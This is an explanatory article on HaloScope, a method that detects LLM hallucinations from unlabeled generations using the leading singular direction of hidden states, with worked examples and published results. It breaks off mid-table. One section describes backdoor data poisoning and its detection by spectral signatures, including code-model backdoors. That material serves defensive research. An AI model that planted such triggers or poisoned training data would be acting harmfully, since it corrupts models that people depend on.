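# Recovering a hallucination subspace from unlabeled language model generations

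## What does it mean to find hallucinations without labels?

Some of what a large language model writes is false, and researchers call such output a hallucination. Hallucination detection is the task of automatically telling false answers from true ones. Many detectors that use a model's internal representations learn from examples that somebody has already labeled true or false, but a smaller group works without labels. One of these, *HaloScope* (Du, Xiao and Li, 2024), collects a model's own answers, finds the direction along which their internal representations vary most, and uses an answer's position along that direction as a clue to whether it is true.

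### What counts as a hallucination

In these experiments, a hallucination is an answer that is false or unsupported. Researchers identify hallucinations by asking the model questions from a public dataset and comparing its answers with the dataset's short reference answers. Du and colleagues scored the match with BLEURT, a learned measure of how similar two texts are, and counted an answer as truthful when the score passed 0.5. More recent tests often use a second language model for the comparison. In *OpenHalDet*, Li, Fang and colleagues (2026) give a judge model the question, the acceptable answers and any known wrong ones, and the judge labels the answer "correct", "hallucination" or "abstention". They drop the abstentions before scoring any detector.

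An answer can include details that the reference doesn't support but that are still true. Suppose the reference answer to "Who wrote Hamlet?" is "William Shakespeare", and the model answers "Shakespeare, who was born in Stratford-upon-Avon". The birthplace is correct, but it isn't in the reference. This answer counts as a hallucination if we flag anything the reference doesn't support, but not if we flag only contradictions and false details.

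*The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks* (Valjakka, Mylläri et al., 2026) measured how much this choice affects the labels. One person labeled 900 answers from three small open models for factual correctness, and automatic judges then labeled the same answers. Under an instruction of the first kind, GPT-5.4 flagged 144 of the 147 Mistral-7B answers that the person had accepted. Under an instruction of the second kind, it flagged 40. A detection score therefore always measures how well a method predicts one study's labeling rule, which may not match the truth.

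### From an answer to a vector

A language model is a stack of layers. As the model processes a token, each layer produces a list of numbers for it, called the hidden state, and passes that list to the next layer. *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying* (Azaria and Mitchell, 2023) examines two models, OPT-6.7b and LLaMA-2-7b, which both have 32 layers and 4,096 numbers in each hidden state. Either model therefore produces 640 hidden states for a twenty-token answer.

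In HaloScope, Du and colleagues put the question in front of the answer, run the whole text through the model, and save only the hidden state of the last token at one chosen layer. That vector is the answer's embedding. The last token is a natural choice because these models process text from left to right. Each hidden state can reflect only the text up to its position, so only the last one can reflect the complete question and answer. Li and colleagues instead average the hidden states over all the tokens of the answer by default.

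An embedding is a point in a space of 4,096 dimensions, so the embeddings of a thousand answers form a cloud of a thousand points. Distances, directions and averages work the same way in this space as they do in two dimensions, though we can't draw the cloud.

### Supervised probes and the price of labels

A model's activations might reflect whether a sentence is true because, as Azaria and Mitchell argue, the model needs some internal notion of truth to continue the sentence well. For example, text that starts with "The sun orbits the Earth" is likely to continue by saying that people used to believe this, while text that starts with "The Earth orbits the sun" is more likely to move on to the other planets.

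They tested the idea with a supervised probe, a small classifier trained on embeddings of sentences labeled true or false. They used 6,084 sentences on six topics. For most topics, they generated the sentences from tables and made false ones by swapping in a value from another row, such as replacing the 1 in "The atomic number of Hydrogen is 1" with another element's number. They trained the probe on five topics and tested it on the sixth. Its average accuracy was 71% to 83%, depending on the language model, compared with 50% for guessing. Researchers compare label-free methods with probes of this kind because the probes give a fair idea of what a classifier can extract from the embeddings when it is trained with labels.

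Azaria and Mitchell got most of their labels with almost no effort because they wrote the sentences themselves. A model's own answers have no table to supply the labels, so someone has to check them, which is slow. The annotators for *MUCH* (2025), a multilingual benchmark, got through roughly 350 claims an hour. At that rate, the full dataset takes about 100 hours.

This argument for label-free methods has weakened, however. *MUCH* used a GPT model to do the labeling instead, for around $50. *When Models Lie, We Learn* (2025) reports a cost of $535 for its GPT-4o labels, against a rough estimate of $3,000 for the question-answering labels in RAGTruth, an earlier dataset. Labeling still has drawbacks. Each label applies to a particular answer, so a new model's answers need new labels. An automatic judge also needs something to check against, and many questions people ask a chatbot have no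 reference answer.

Unlabeled generations are a model's own answers, collected without marking which are true, and they have neither problem. A deployed model produces them continually and already computes the hidden states as it writes. Du and colleagues simulated such a collection from existing question sets. One of these, TruthfulQA, has 817 questions that invite common misconceptions. After setting some aside for validation and testing, they had 512 unlabeled answers left.

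### A mixture with unknown parts

Du and colleagues describe the collection as a mixture of two distributions:

M = (1 − π) · T + π · H

Here T is the distribution of truthful question-and-answer pairs, H is the distribution of hallucinated ones, and M is what an observer sees. The hallucination rate π is the share of answers in the collection that are hallucinated. If π is 0.3, a collection of 512 answers would contain about 154 hallucinations. The observer doesn't know π or which answers are hallucinated.

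Du and colleagues expect π to be moderately small when most of a model's answers are truthful. In the human-labeled sample of Valjakka and colleagues, π was 30% on TriviaQA (trivia questions), 31% on TruthfulQA and 72% on HotpotQA, whose questions require combining several facts. They built the sample to compare labeling methods and warn against using it to estimate how often models hallucinate in general. Still, the same three models answered the questions in all three datasets, so π depends on the questions as well as on the model.

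If we swap the names T and H and replace π with 1 − π, the formula still describes exactly the same collection. So even if the data fall into two cleanly separated groups, they don't show which group contains the false answers. Identifying it requires an extra assumption, for instance that false answers are the minority or that they lie further from the average.

### The longest direction of a cloud

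The tool for finding structure in the cloud is singular value decomposition, a standard operation of linear algebra. Stack the N embeddings as the rows of a matrix F. First comes centering: compute the average embedding and subtract it from every row, which moves the middle of the cloud to the origin. The decomposition then factors the matrix as

F = U Σ Vᵀ

where the columns of V, the right singular vectors, are perpendicular directions in embedding space, and the diagonal entries of Σ, the singular values, measure how far the cloud extends along each. The first column, v₁, is the leading direction. Among all vectors v of length one, it is the one that maximizes

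Σᵢ (fᵢ · v)²

the sum of the squared projections of the centered embeddings fᵢ onto v.

In a cloud of points shaped like a rugby ball, the leading direction runs from tip to tip. The line along this direction is also the best fit to the cloud, meaning that it minimizes the sum of squared perpendicular distances from the points to the line. By Pythagoras, each point's squared distance from the origin equals its squared projection onto the line plus its squared distance from the line. The distance from the origin is fixed, so, as the textbook chapter *Singular Value Decomposition (SVD)* explains, minimizing the squared distances to the line is the same as maximizing the squared projections.

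On centered data, this is principal component analysis. The right singular vectors are the principal components, and each squared singular value divided by N is the variance along its component. Without centering, the best line through the origin would largely point towards the mean of the data, and so reflect what the answers have in common.

A toy case with two numbers per embedding shows the whole procedure. Four answers have embeddings A at (7, 3), B at (3, 3), C at (5, 4) and D at (5, 2). Their average is (5, 3), so centering moves them to (2, 0), (−2, 0), (0, 1) and (0, −1). The squared projections sum to 8 on the horizontal axis, 2 on the vertical axis, and a value in between on any slanted line, so the leading direction is horizontal. A and B each have a squared projection of 4 on it, and C and D each have 0.

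The leading direction v₁ is computed only from the embeddings, so changing which of the four answers are labeled true would not change it. In a real collection, the embeddings may vary most by topic, answer length or phrasing, and v₁ would then capture that difference rather than the difference between true and false answers.

### Scoring a detector

Researchers use labels only at the end, to test whether a direction is related to truth. The usual measure is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the probability that the detector gives a randomly chosen hallucinated answer a higher risk score than a randomly chosen truthful one, with ties counted as half. Suppose three hallucinated answers score 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3, and two truthful ones score 0.5 and 0.2. The hallucinated answer scores higher in five of the six possible pairs (the exception is 0.3 against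 0.5), so AUROC is 5/6, or about 83%. Chance is 50%. Hussain and Kantarcioglu (2026) prefer AUROC in *PARALLAX* because it needs no cut-off between "risky" and "safe" and doesn't depend on π, the share of hallucinated answers, so they can compare datasets with different values of π.

*Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation* (2025) reports values of 91% to 94% on 224 texts for probes trained on automatically produced labels.

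Now use the squared projection from the toy case as the risk score, and suppose two of the four answers are hallucinated.

| Hallucinated answers | Their scores | Scores of the truthful answers | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 4, 4 | 0, 0 | 100% |
| C and D | 0, 0 | 4, 4 | 0% |
| A and C | 4, 0 | 4, 0 | 50% |

The cloud, the leading direction and the scores are identical in all three rows. The middle row shows a perfect detector read backwards, which scores 100% when flipped. Choosing which way to read a score, called its orientation, requires information about which generations are hallucinations, and an unlabeled collection doesn't contain it.

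These figures also depend on the labeling rule. Perplexity, a simple detector, rates an answer as riskier when the model assigned its words lower probability. Du and colleagues tested it on TruthfulQA answers from LLaMA-2-7b-chat. With BLEURT labels, its AUROC was 57%, slightly better than chance. With labels from ROUGE-L, which counts overlapping word sequences, it was 43%, slightly worse than chance.

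### Training on guesses

A score of this kind can be used to rank answers and also to produce pseudo-labels, which are automatically assigned labels that training treats as correct. HaloScope labels answers with large projections as hallucinated and the rest as truthful, then trains a classifier on those labels. Li and colleagues therefore classify it as "pseudo-label fitting", while Azaria and Mitchell's probe counts as supervised. A judge model's labels are also automatic, but the judge has seen a reference answer, whereas HaloScope derives its pseudo-labels from the shape of the cloud.

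A classifier trained on pseudo-labels can become more accurate than the score that produced them if the wrong labels are roughly random and not too numerous, because it can average over the errors. If the score actually separates long answers from short ones, the classifier will learn to recognize length instead of hallucination, and it may still fit its training labels very well.

The method then depends entirely on the first direction. In their conference slides, Du and colleagues justify trusting it by arguing that truthful answers lie close to the origin after centering, so the first principal component "will point to the hallucinations to maximize variance". This conclusion follows if the hallucinated answers lie far from the origin and mostly along a common line. Whether a language model's answers are arranged that way is an empirical question that algebra can't settle.

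## How does HaloScope turn unlabeled answers into a detector?

HaloScope first gives every answer in an unlabeled collection a membership score, which should be high for hallucinated answers and low for truthful ones. It then trains a small neural network on pseudo-labels derived from these scores. The network alone classifies new answers.

### Collecting and embedding the answers

Du and colleagues prompt the model with a short instruction followed by a question. For TruthfulQA and TriviaQA, the instruction is "Answer the question concisely", and a typical question is "What happens if you eat after 8pm?" For CoQA (questions from conversations) and TyDiQA-GP (reading comprehension), the prompt also contains a passage with the information needed. The model generates one answer per question by beam search, which keeps the five most probable partial answers at each step and returns the most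 probable complete one.

Each answer's embedding is the last token's hidden state at one chosen layer. For LLaMA-2 models, Du and colleagues take this vector from the layer's output. For OPT models, they take it from the output of the layer's feedforward network because that worked better.

For TruthfulQA and LLaMA-2-7b-chat, the result is a matrix F with 512 rows and 4,096 columns. HaloScope centers it and applies singular value decomposition. The 512 centered points can vary in at most 511 perpendicular directions, far fewer than the 4,096 dimensions available. HaloScope keeps only the first k directions, and Du and colleagues tried k from 1 to 10.

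### Why a large projection should mean a hallucination

With k = 1, the membership score of answer i is its squared projection on the leading direction:

ζᵢ = (fᵢ · v₁)²

Du and colleagues expect hallucinated answers to score high because of where their embeddings lie. Suppose most answers are truthful and have similar embeddings. The average embedding is then close to theirs, so after centering they sit near the origin, while the few hallucinated answers lie further out. The leading direction maximizes the sum of squared projections. Because the projections are squared, a point four times as far out along the same line adds sixteen times as much to the sum. The leading direction therefore turns towards the hallucinated answers, which have the largest projections on it.

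In a two-dimensional example, two truthful answers have embeddings at (−1, 0.5), two more at (−1, −0.5), and one hallucinated answer at (4, 0). Their average is (0, 0), so centering doesn't move them. The squared projections sum to 4 × 1 + 16 = 20 on the horizontal axis and 4 × 0.25 + 0 = 1 on the vertical axis, with values in between on slanted lines. The leading direction is therefore horizontal. Each truthful answer scores (−1)² = 1, and the hallucinated answer scores 4² = 16.

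The hallucinated answer contributes 16 of the 20 units of squared horizontal distance that determine the leading direction. Truthful answers outnumber it four to one, so the average lies closer to them, and the hallucinated answer is four times as far from the average horizontally as they are.

HaloScope has to use this average because it has no labeled clean data. *Foundations of Unknown-aware Machine Learning* (Du, 2025) describes an earlier method with the same kind of score that subtracts the average of labeled clean data instead. Outliers in the unlabeled data can't shift that average.

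The argument depends on several assumptions:

- The hidden states differ between true and false answers. Du and colleagues acknowledge that the method relies heavily on this.
- Truthful answers are the majority. If the four answers on the left of the example were the hallucinated ones, the calculation would be the same and the one truthful answer would score 16.
- Hallucinated answers stray from the average along a shared line. If each one were wrong in its own way and lay out along its own axis, no single direction could collect them.
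- Nothing else spreads the cloud more than hallucination does.

The last assumption fails in the example if the truthful answers move from (−1, ±0.5) to (−1, ±3), as might happen if they covered two very different topics. The average is still (0, 0), but the squared projections on the vertical axis now sum to 4 × 9 = 36, which is more than the 20 on the horizontal axis, so the leading direction becomes vertical. Each truthful answer then scores 9 and the hallucinated one scores 0, so the ranking is reversed.

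Du and colleagues state their central claim cautiously, writing that hallucinated samples "may exhibit anomalous behavior" and lie farther from the center. To support it, they plot the membership scores of TyDiQA-GP answers at the 14th layer of LLaMA-2-7b-chat and find a "reasonable separation" between truthful and hallucinated answers. The plot covers only one dataset and one layer, and it doesn't show which of the assumptions hold.

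### Using more than one direction

The leading direction may capture something other than hallucination, or hallucinated answers may differ from truthful ones in several ways. HaloScope can therefore add up projections on the first k singular directions, which together span the hallucination subspace:

ζᵢ = (1/k) · Σⱼ σⱼ (fᵢ · vⱼ)², for j from 1 to k

Here σⱼ is the singular value for direction vⱼ. The factor 1/k makes the sum an average and doesn't change the ranking of answers for a given k. Without the weights σⱼ, the sum would be the squared length of the embedding's projection onto the subspace. *VLMGuard* (2024), a related method for detecting malicious prompts, uses the same kind of weighted sum.

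In the original five-point example, the singular values are √20 ≈ 4.47 and 1. The weighted score with two directions is

- ½ × (4.47 × 1 + 1 × 0.25) ≈ 2.36 for each truthful answer, and
- ½ × (4.47 × 16 + 1 × 0) ≈ 35.78 for the hallucinated answer.

In the altered example, where the truthful answers lie at (−1, ±3), the singular values are 6 and 4.47. The table compares the scores in both cases.

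| Case | Answer | One direction | Two directions, no weights | Two directions, weighted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Truthful, (−1, ±0.5) | 1 | 0.63 | 2.36 |
| Original | Hallucinated, (4, 0) | 16 | 8 | 35.78 |
| Altered | Truthful, (−1, ±3) | 9 | 5 | 29.24 |
| Altered | Hallucinated, (4, 0) | 0 | 8 | 35.78 |

Adding the second direction does little harm in the original case and restores the correct order of the answers in the altered case. A larger k therefore gives some protection when the leading direction captures the wrong thing, but each further direction can also add variation unrelated to truth.

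The weights have the opposite effect, increasing the leading direction's share of the score. That direction already contributes the most without them, because the squared projections on vⱼ, summed over all answers, equal σⱼ². Multiplying by σⱼ raises this total to σⱼ³. In the original case the weights help, and the hallucinated answer scores about 15 times as much as a truthful one instead of about 13 times. In the altered case they shrink the hallucinated answer's lead from 60% to 22%.

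When Du and colleagues removed the weights, AUROC fell by 0.8 to 3.8 points across two datasets and two models. Most of the drops were small, but they are consistent with the top directions being more informative in those datasets.

### What squaring discards

The sign of a projection shows which side of the average an answer lies on. Squaring removes the sign, so an answer at (−4, 0) would score 16, the same as the hallucinated answer at (4, 0).

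The score squares the projection because the sign of v₁ is arbitrary. If v₁ is a leading direction, −v₁ is one too, and a positive projection could mean "hallucinated" in one run and "truthful" in the next. The squared projection is the same for both. Squaring also lets the score catch hallucinated answers that lie far out along v₁ in either direction.

The loss is greatest when the two groups lie equally far from the average. Suppose two truthful answers lie at (−2, 0) and two hallucinated ones at (2, 0). The leading direction separates them perfectly, but all four have a membership score of 4. HaloScope's score only measures how far an answer lies from the average, so it can separate truthful answers at one end of a direction from hallucinated ones at the other only if one group lies further out.

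### From scores to a classifier

HaloScope next splits the collection at a threshold T (unrelated to the distribution T in the mixture formula). Answers with ζᵢ > T form the candidate hallucinated set, and the rest form the candidate truthful set. In the original five-point example, T = 5 would put every answer in the correct set. Du and colleagues chose T, k and the layer using a separate validation set of 100 questions.

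The classifier is a neural network with two layers of weights. It takes the full embedding as input, passes it through 1,024 hidden units and outputs one number, g, which should be positive for truthful answers and negative for hallucinated ones. Training aims to minimize

R = (share of candidate truthful answers with g ≤ 0) + (share of candidate hallucinated answers with g > 0)

Each share is a fraction of its own set, so a small hallucinated set counts as much as a large truthful one. The shares jump when an answer's g crosses zero and stay flat otherwise, so gradient descent, the usual training procedure, has no slope to follow. Du and colleagues therefore replace the jump with the sigmoid, a smooth S-shaped curve.

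For embeddings of 4,096 numbers, this network has about 4.2 million weights, but on TruthfulQA it has only 512 answers to learn from. It could memorize all the pseudo-labels, including the wrong ones. The short training probably limits this. Du and colleagues train for 50 passes through the data in batches of 512 answers, so on TruthfulQA each pass is one update, for 50 in total.

The network can also classify an answer differently than its membership score would suggest. In the original five-point example, the network could easily learn to classify answers to the right of some vertical line as hallucinated. It would then classify a new answer at (−4, 0) as truthful, even though that answer would have a membership score of 16. Squaring discards which side of the average an answer lies on, but the network can recover this information if most of the candidate hallucinated set lies on one side.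 This may partly explain why Du and colleagues found that the network beat the plain membership score on all four datasets for LLaMA-2-7b-chat.

To judge a new answer, HaloScope computes its embedding, runs the network and converts the output into a truthfulness score between 0 and 1:

S = eᵍ / (1 + eᵍ)

A high S indicates a truthful answer, whereas a high ζ indicates a hallucinated one. To get a yes-or-no decision, a user picks a cut-off λ and accepts answers with S ≥ λ.

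### Other versions of the method

Later papers often test a simpler method under the name HaloScope. Li and colleagues use the last layer by default, leave out the singular-value weights and replace the network with logistic regression, which can only separate answers with a flat boundary in embedding space. They also use the true labels of the training answers to choose k, the threshold and the orientation, so their version depends on labels. The version in *SpanUQ* (2026) applies principal component analysis and then logistic regression to averaged last-layer states, with about 17,000 training sequences.

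*Harnessing Reasoning Trajectories for Hallucination Detection via Answer-agreement Representation Shaping* (2026) stays closer to the original. It derives pseudo-labels from the first k components and trains a small network on them. It uses a validation set to choose k, the percentile at which to split the answers, and whether a high score means "hallucinated" or "truthful". In the 2024 formulas, a high membership score always means "hallucinated". A HaloScope result in one of these papers, good or bad, may therefore be weak evidence about the original algorithm.

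### The cost of checking a new answer

Many competing detectors ask the model the same question several times and treat disagreement between the answers as a sign of possible hallucination. SelfCheckGPT, for instance, checks whether the extra answers support or contradict the original one. According to Du and colleagues, the computation needed to write one answer of m tokens grows with the square of its length, O(m²), because the model relates each new token to all the earlier ones. Sampling K answers takes O(Km²) computation, and they used K = 10 for these competitors. HaloScope needs only the original answer, its hidden state and one run of the small network.

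Li and colleagues timed their version on Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, averaging over four datasets. HaloScope took 4.8 seconds per 100 examples, about the same as perplexity (4.5 seconds). Six methods that compare five extra answers per question took 434 to 444 seconds, roughly 90 times as long.

Those times appear to leave out the original answers, which a chatbot has to write anyway. Five extra answers to each of 100 questions took about 435 seconds, so one answer to each should take about 87. Adding 87 seconds to both times gives roughly 522 seconds for the sampling methods and 92 for HaloScope, so the sampling methods take about six times as long. *HalluSAE* (2026) reports similar ratios for SelfCheckGPT, which uses 5 times as much computation as running the model without a detector when it takes five samples, and 10 times as much when it takes ten.

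Using HaloScope to save computation requires access to the model's hidden states. SelfCheckGPT needs only text, so it also works on a commercial model available only through the company's servers.

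## Where did the idea that the leading direction exposes bad examples come from?

The squared projection on the leading direction is older than HaloScope. It came from work on protecting averages from corrupted data. *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks* (Tran, Li and Mądry, 2018) used the same formula to find tampered images in a training set.

### Corrupted data in many dimensions

Robust statistics, which dates from the 1960s, is the study of estimates that stay accurate when some of the data are bad. It starts from the fact that a single extreme value can move an ordinary average as far as you like. Peter Huber modeled such data as a mixture in which a share ε of the points comes from arbitrary noise and the rest from the distribution of interest. HaloScope's mixture of truthful and hallucinated answers is the same model, with π in place of ε. In *Recent Advances in Algorithmic High-Dimensional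 Robust Statistics*, Diakonikolas and Kane (2019) mostly study a harsher version, in which an adversary inspects the data and replaces up to a share ε of the points. They require ε to be below one half.

Diakonikolas and Kane explain that the obvious defense against bad points, finding and deleting them, fails in high dimensions because bad points can move the average a long way even though none of them looks suspicious individually. Suppose clean points vary with standard deviation 1 along each of 4,096 dimensions. A typical clean point then lies about √4,096 = 64 from their average, by Pythagoras. If 5% of the data are bad points that all sit at one spot, also 64 from that average, none of them is unusually far out, but together they move the average by 0.05 × 64 = 3.2.

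What gives them away is that they all lie in the same direction. Along it, the variance of the whole collection is

0.95 × 1 + 0.05 × 0.95 × 64² ≈ 196

and along every perpendicular direction it is slightly below 1. The leading direction therefore points at the bad group. Early algorithms based on this effect needed too much data and computation for most uses, until Diakonikolas, Kamath and colleagues (2017), in *Being Robust (in High Dimensions) Can Be Practical*, reduced both.

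*Sever* (Diakonikolas, Kamath and colleagues, 2018) applied the effect to gradients. An example's gradient is a vector that describes how the model's error on that example changes with each parameter. Bad examples can distort a trained model only if their gradients are large and consistently point in a similar direction, which produces a large singular value. Sever trains a model, subtracts the average gradient from each example's gradient, scores each example by its squared projection on the top singular vector, removes some of the highest-scoring examples and trains again. On a spam dataset with 1% corrupted examples, its test error was 7.4%, compared with 13.4% to 20.5% for other defenses and 3% without any corruption.

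As a safeguard, Sever stops removing examples once the variance along the leading direction is small enough to be normal. HaloScope has no such check. Every dataset has a leading direction, and HaloScope scores answers along it whether or not the variance is unusually large. Sever's task is also easier because it only has to protect the model and can ignore bad examples that do no damage, while HaloScope has to classify every answer.

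### Spectral signatures

In a backdoor attack, someone adds mislabeled images with a small mark to a training set. For example, the attacker might put a brown pixel on pictures of cars and label them "cat". The trained network classifies ordinary images correctly but classifies almost any car with that pixel as a cat.

Tran and colleagues look for the planted images as follows:

1. Train a network on the suspect data.
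2. For each label, collect the network's internal representations of the images with that label, subtract their average and stack them as a matrix.
3. Find the matrix's top right singular vector and score each image by its squared projection on it.
4. Remove the highest-scoring images, 1.5 times as many as the assumed maximum number of poisoned ones, and retrain.

Working through one label at a time keeps differences between classes from dominating the leading direction.

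To show when this works, they write the covariance matrix of the mixture, which records its variance in every direction, as

Σ = (1 − ε)Σ_clean + εΣ_bad + ε(1 − ε)ΔΔᵀ

where Δ is the difference between the means of the two groups. The first two terms are the spread within the groups, and the last adds variance only along Δ. If it is large enough, the leading direction turns towards Δ. Their condition is

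‖Δ‖² ≥ 6σ²/ε

where σ² is the most that either group varies in any direction. The lemma then promises a cut-off on the distance from the average along the leading direction, with less than a share ε of the clean points above it and less than a share ε of the bad points below it. For ε = 0.05, the means must be about 11σ apart. Smaller groups have to lie further away because they add less variance.

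The lemma is stated for every ε below one half, but its proof drops a factor of 1 − 2ε. The clean mean lies ε‖Δ‖ from the overall average and the bad mean lies (1 − ε)‖Δ‖ from it, so the distances differ by only (1 − 2ε)‖Δ‖. This difference is 90% of ‖Δ‖ at ε = 0.05, where the error hardly matters, but only 40% at ε = 0.3, where the lemma can fail.

For example, means 4.47 apart with σ = 1 just meet the condition at ε = 0.3. If half of each group lies one unit to the left of its mean and half one unit to the right, the clean points are 0.34 or 2.34 from the overall average, and the bad ones 2.13 or 4.13. Any cut-off then flags at least half of the clean points or misses at least half of the bad ones. The score still ranks the points better than chance, with an AUROC of 75%, but falls well short of the claimed separation. This matters for HaloScope because about 30% of the answers were hallucinated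 in two of the three datasets that Valjakka and colleagues labeled.

Backdoor attacks usually involve a much smaller share of bad examples. Tran and colleagues tested their method on CIFAR-10, which has 5,000 training images for each of ten labels. They added 250 or 500 poisoned images to one label. When they added planes labeled as birds, the top singular value of the bird representations rose from 1,194 to 1,613, while the second rose only from 1,116 to 1,207.

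Their main results cover 16 attacks. Before the removal step, the backdoor worked on 74% to 99.9% of marked test images. The removal step caught every poisoned image in nine attacks and left at most 57 in the others. After retraining, the networks misclassified marked images at most one percentage point more often than a network trained on clean data.

The same procedure failed on raw pixels. Tran and colleagues suggest that training amplifies the mark inside the network because the mark alone is enough to predict the label. They also merged cats and dogs into a single "pets" class to increase the variation among clean images, and the method still removed all or nearly all of the poisoned images.

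Later tests on models of computer code were less favorable. Le, Le-Cong and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Spectral Signature in Code Backdoor Detection*, tried three kinds of trigger at three poisoning rates. In six of the nine cases, other settings worked better than those used in earlier studies. In one of these cases, the attack still worked 100% of the time with the earlier settings, but 4% of the time with better ones.

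The best number of directions depended on the share of examples that were poisoned. At 1%, attacks succeeded 98% of the time on average when the defense used one to three directions, and 11% when it used ten or more. This fits the covariance formula, in which a very small group adds little variance and may not show up in the top few directions. At 5% and 10%, fewer directions worked slightly better. Le and colleagues found no setting that worked everywhere, so someone who doesn't know the poisoned share can't be sure how many directions to use.

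### SAL: measuring from labeled normal data

*How Does Unlabeled Data Provably Help Out-of-Distribution Detection?* (Du, Fang and colleagues, 2024) used the score for a different problem, recognizing images from classes that were not in a classifier's training data. Its method, SAL (Separate And Learn), is the one most similar to HaloScope. Xuefeng Du is a lead author of both the SAL and HaloScope papers, which became chapters 8 and 10 of Du's dissertation.

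SAL starts with normal images that have class labels and an unlabeled mixture in which a share π of the images are outliers. It trains a classifier on the labeled images and averages their gradients to get a reference gradient. For each unlabeled image, it computes a gradient using the classifier's own predicted label and subtracts the reference. The image's score is the squared projection of this difference on the top singular vector. The threshold T can be set so that, for example, 95% of the labeled normal images score below it.

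SAL then trains a second classifier to tell the labeled normal images from the unlabeled ones above T. Only the outlier labels in this training set are guesses, whereas in HaloScope the labels for both classes are guesses.

Du and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 0.9, SAL's filter makes few errors of either kind:

- The share of normal images it flags is at most 8βR/T plus sampling error. R is the lowest average loss that any classifier of the chosen type can reach on normal data, and β limits how quickly gradients change as the parameters change.
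- The share of outliers it misses is at most δ plus sampling error, and δ is zero if ζ ≥ 2.011√(8βR) + 1.011√π.

The quantity ζ is a minimum distance between the average gradient of normal data and the average gradient of the mixture. If R is zero and π is 0.1, the second condition requires ζ to be at least 0.32.

The proof assumes that the loss is smooth, that the parameters are bounded, and that the predicted label never gives a higher loss than any other label. It also assumes that the gap ζ exists for every classifier that does well on normal data. Du and colleagues measured ζ in their experiments and report that the conditions are easy to meet.

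The sampling error is harder to dismiss. It shrinks in proportion to √(d/n), where d is the number of parameters and n is the number of labeled images. The paper's network has roughly 2.2 million parameters and there were 25,000 labeled images, so the square root is about 9. An error rate can't exceed 1, so the theorem explains why the filter might work but doesn't predict how well.

SAL worked well in tests. With the 100-class dataset CIFAR-100 as the normal data and π = 0.1, it wrongly accepted an average of 1.9% of outliers at a cut-off that accepted 95% of normal images. WOODS, an earlier method that uses the same kinds of data, wrongly accepted 7.8%. Much of SAL's success came from the second classifier. When Du and colleagues used only the projection score on test images, that error rate was 33.6%.

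They also varied π, using images of textures as the outliers. At π = 0.1 the filter missed 30% of the outliers and flagged 3.7% of the normal images. At π = 0.9 it missed 26% and flagged 4.8%. The filter still works when most of the images are outliers because its reference gradient comes only from labeled normal images.

### What HaloScope keeps and what it loses

| | Spectral signatures | SAL | HaloScope |
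|---|---|---|---|
| Bad group | Mislabeled images with a planted mark | Images from unfamiliar classes | False or unsupported answers |
| Size of the bad group | 250 or 500 images added to 5,000 | 10% of the mixture by default | Unknown, expected to be a minority |
| Center | Average of all images with the same label | Average gradient of labeled normal images | Average of all unlabeled answers |
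| Guarantee | If the group means are far enough apart | If the average gradients differ enough and the samples are large | None |

The spectral-signature method and HaloScope both subtract an average that includes the bad examples. The lemma of Tran and colleagues could therefore apply to HaloScope if hallucinated answers were shifted far enough in a common direction. In a backdoor attack, the planted mark creates that shift, and the spectral-signature method examines one label at a time, which limits other variation. Hallucinated answers share no planted mark, and Du and colleagues pool answers to questions on many topics.

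Supervised probes give a rough idea of whether the shift could be large enough. At π = 0.3, the condition requires the two means to be 4.47σ apart. If both groups followed bell curves along the line between their means, a probe trained with labels could reach an AUROC of about 99.9%. The probes described earlier did much worse, with accuracies of 71% to 83% in one study and AUROCs of 91% to 94% in another, so real embeddings probably don't meet the condition. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, so HaloScope could still work, but the lemma wouldn't explain why.

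SAL's guarantee doesn't apply to HaloScope either, because its proof starts from the gap ζ between the average of normal data and the average of the mixture. HaloScope centers the data on the mixture's own average, so the average deviation is zero by construction, however many answers are hallucinated, and the proof's first step fails. A set of answers known to be truthful would provide the missing reference average, but someone would have to label them.

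## How well did HaloScope do in its own experiments, and how much did labels help?

In 2024, HaloScope scored higher than every other detector that Du and colleagues tried, with AUROCs of 76% to 94% on LLaMA-2-7b-chat. Their experiments used language models from 2022 and 2023, and later tests gave different results. In *Harnessing Reasoning Trajectories for Hallucination Detection via Answer-agreement Representation Shaping*, for example, Zhang and colleagues ran a version of HaloScope on the newer Qwen3-8B and got an AUROC of 58% on TruthfulQA, compared with 79% in the original experiments. The original figures also depend on some labels, because Du and colleagues used 100 labeled answers per dataset to choose the method's settings.

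### The 2024 experiments

The four datasets are TruthfulQA (817 questions), TyDiQA-GP (3,696), CoQA (7,983) and TriviaQA (9,960). Du and colleagues set aside 25% of each for testing and 100 questions for validation, and treated the model's answers to the rest as unlabeled. That left 512 unlabeled answers for TruthfulQA but about 7,370 for TriviaQA.

HaloScope used two sizes of LLaMA-2-chat (7 and 13 billion parameters) and two of OPT (6.7 and 13 billion), without further training. It labeled the answers with BLEURT, using a cut-off of 0.5.

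The rivals included perplexity and SelfCheckGPT, as well as four other methods that sample ten extra answers per question:

- Length-normalized entropy measures how improbable the model found the words of its sampled answers, adjusted for length.
- Semantic entropy groups the samples by meaning and measures how widely they spread over the groups.
- Lexical similarity measures how much the samples' wording overlaps.
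- EigenScore measures how much the samples' hidden states vary.

Two other methods question the model directly. One asks it to rate its confidence in its answer from 0 to 100, and the other asks whether the answer is true. Both performed close to chance, with AUROCs of 46% to 57%.

### Large leads on two datasets, small ones on the others

The table compares HaloScope with the best of these eight rivals in each case.

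| Model | Dataset | Test questions | HaloScope AUROC (%) | Best rival AUROC (%) | Lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-2-7b-chat | TruthfulQA | 204 | 78.64 | 62.17 (semantic entropy) | 16.5 |
| LLaMA-2-7b-chat | TriviaQA | 2,490 | 77.40 | 75.96 (lexical similarity) | 1.4 |
| LLaMA-2-7b-chat | CoQA | 1,996 | 76.42 | 74.70 (lexical similarity) | 1.7 |
| LLaMA-2-7b-chat | TyDiQA-GP | 924 | 94.04 | 78.45 (perplexity) | 15.6 |
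| OPT-6.7b | TruthfulQA | 204 | 73.17 | 59.13 (perplexity) | 14.0 |
| OPT-6.7b | TriviaQA | 2,490 | 72.36 | 71.49 (SelfCheckGPT) | 0.9 |
| OPT-6.7b | CoQA | 1,996 | 77.64 | 71.23 (length-normalized entropy) | 6.4 |
| OPT-6.7b | TyDiQA-GP | 924 | 80.98 | 75.28 (SelfCheckGPT) | 5.7 |

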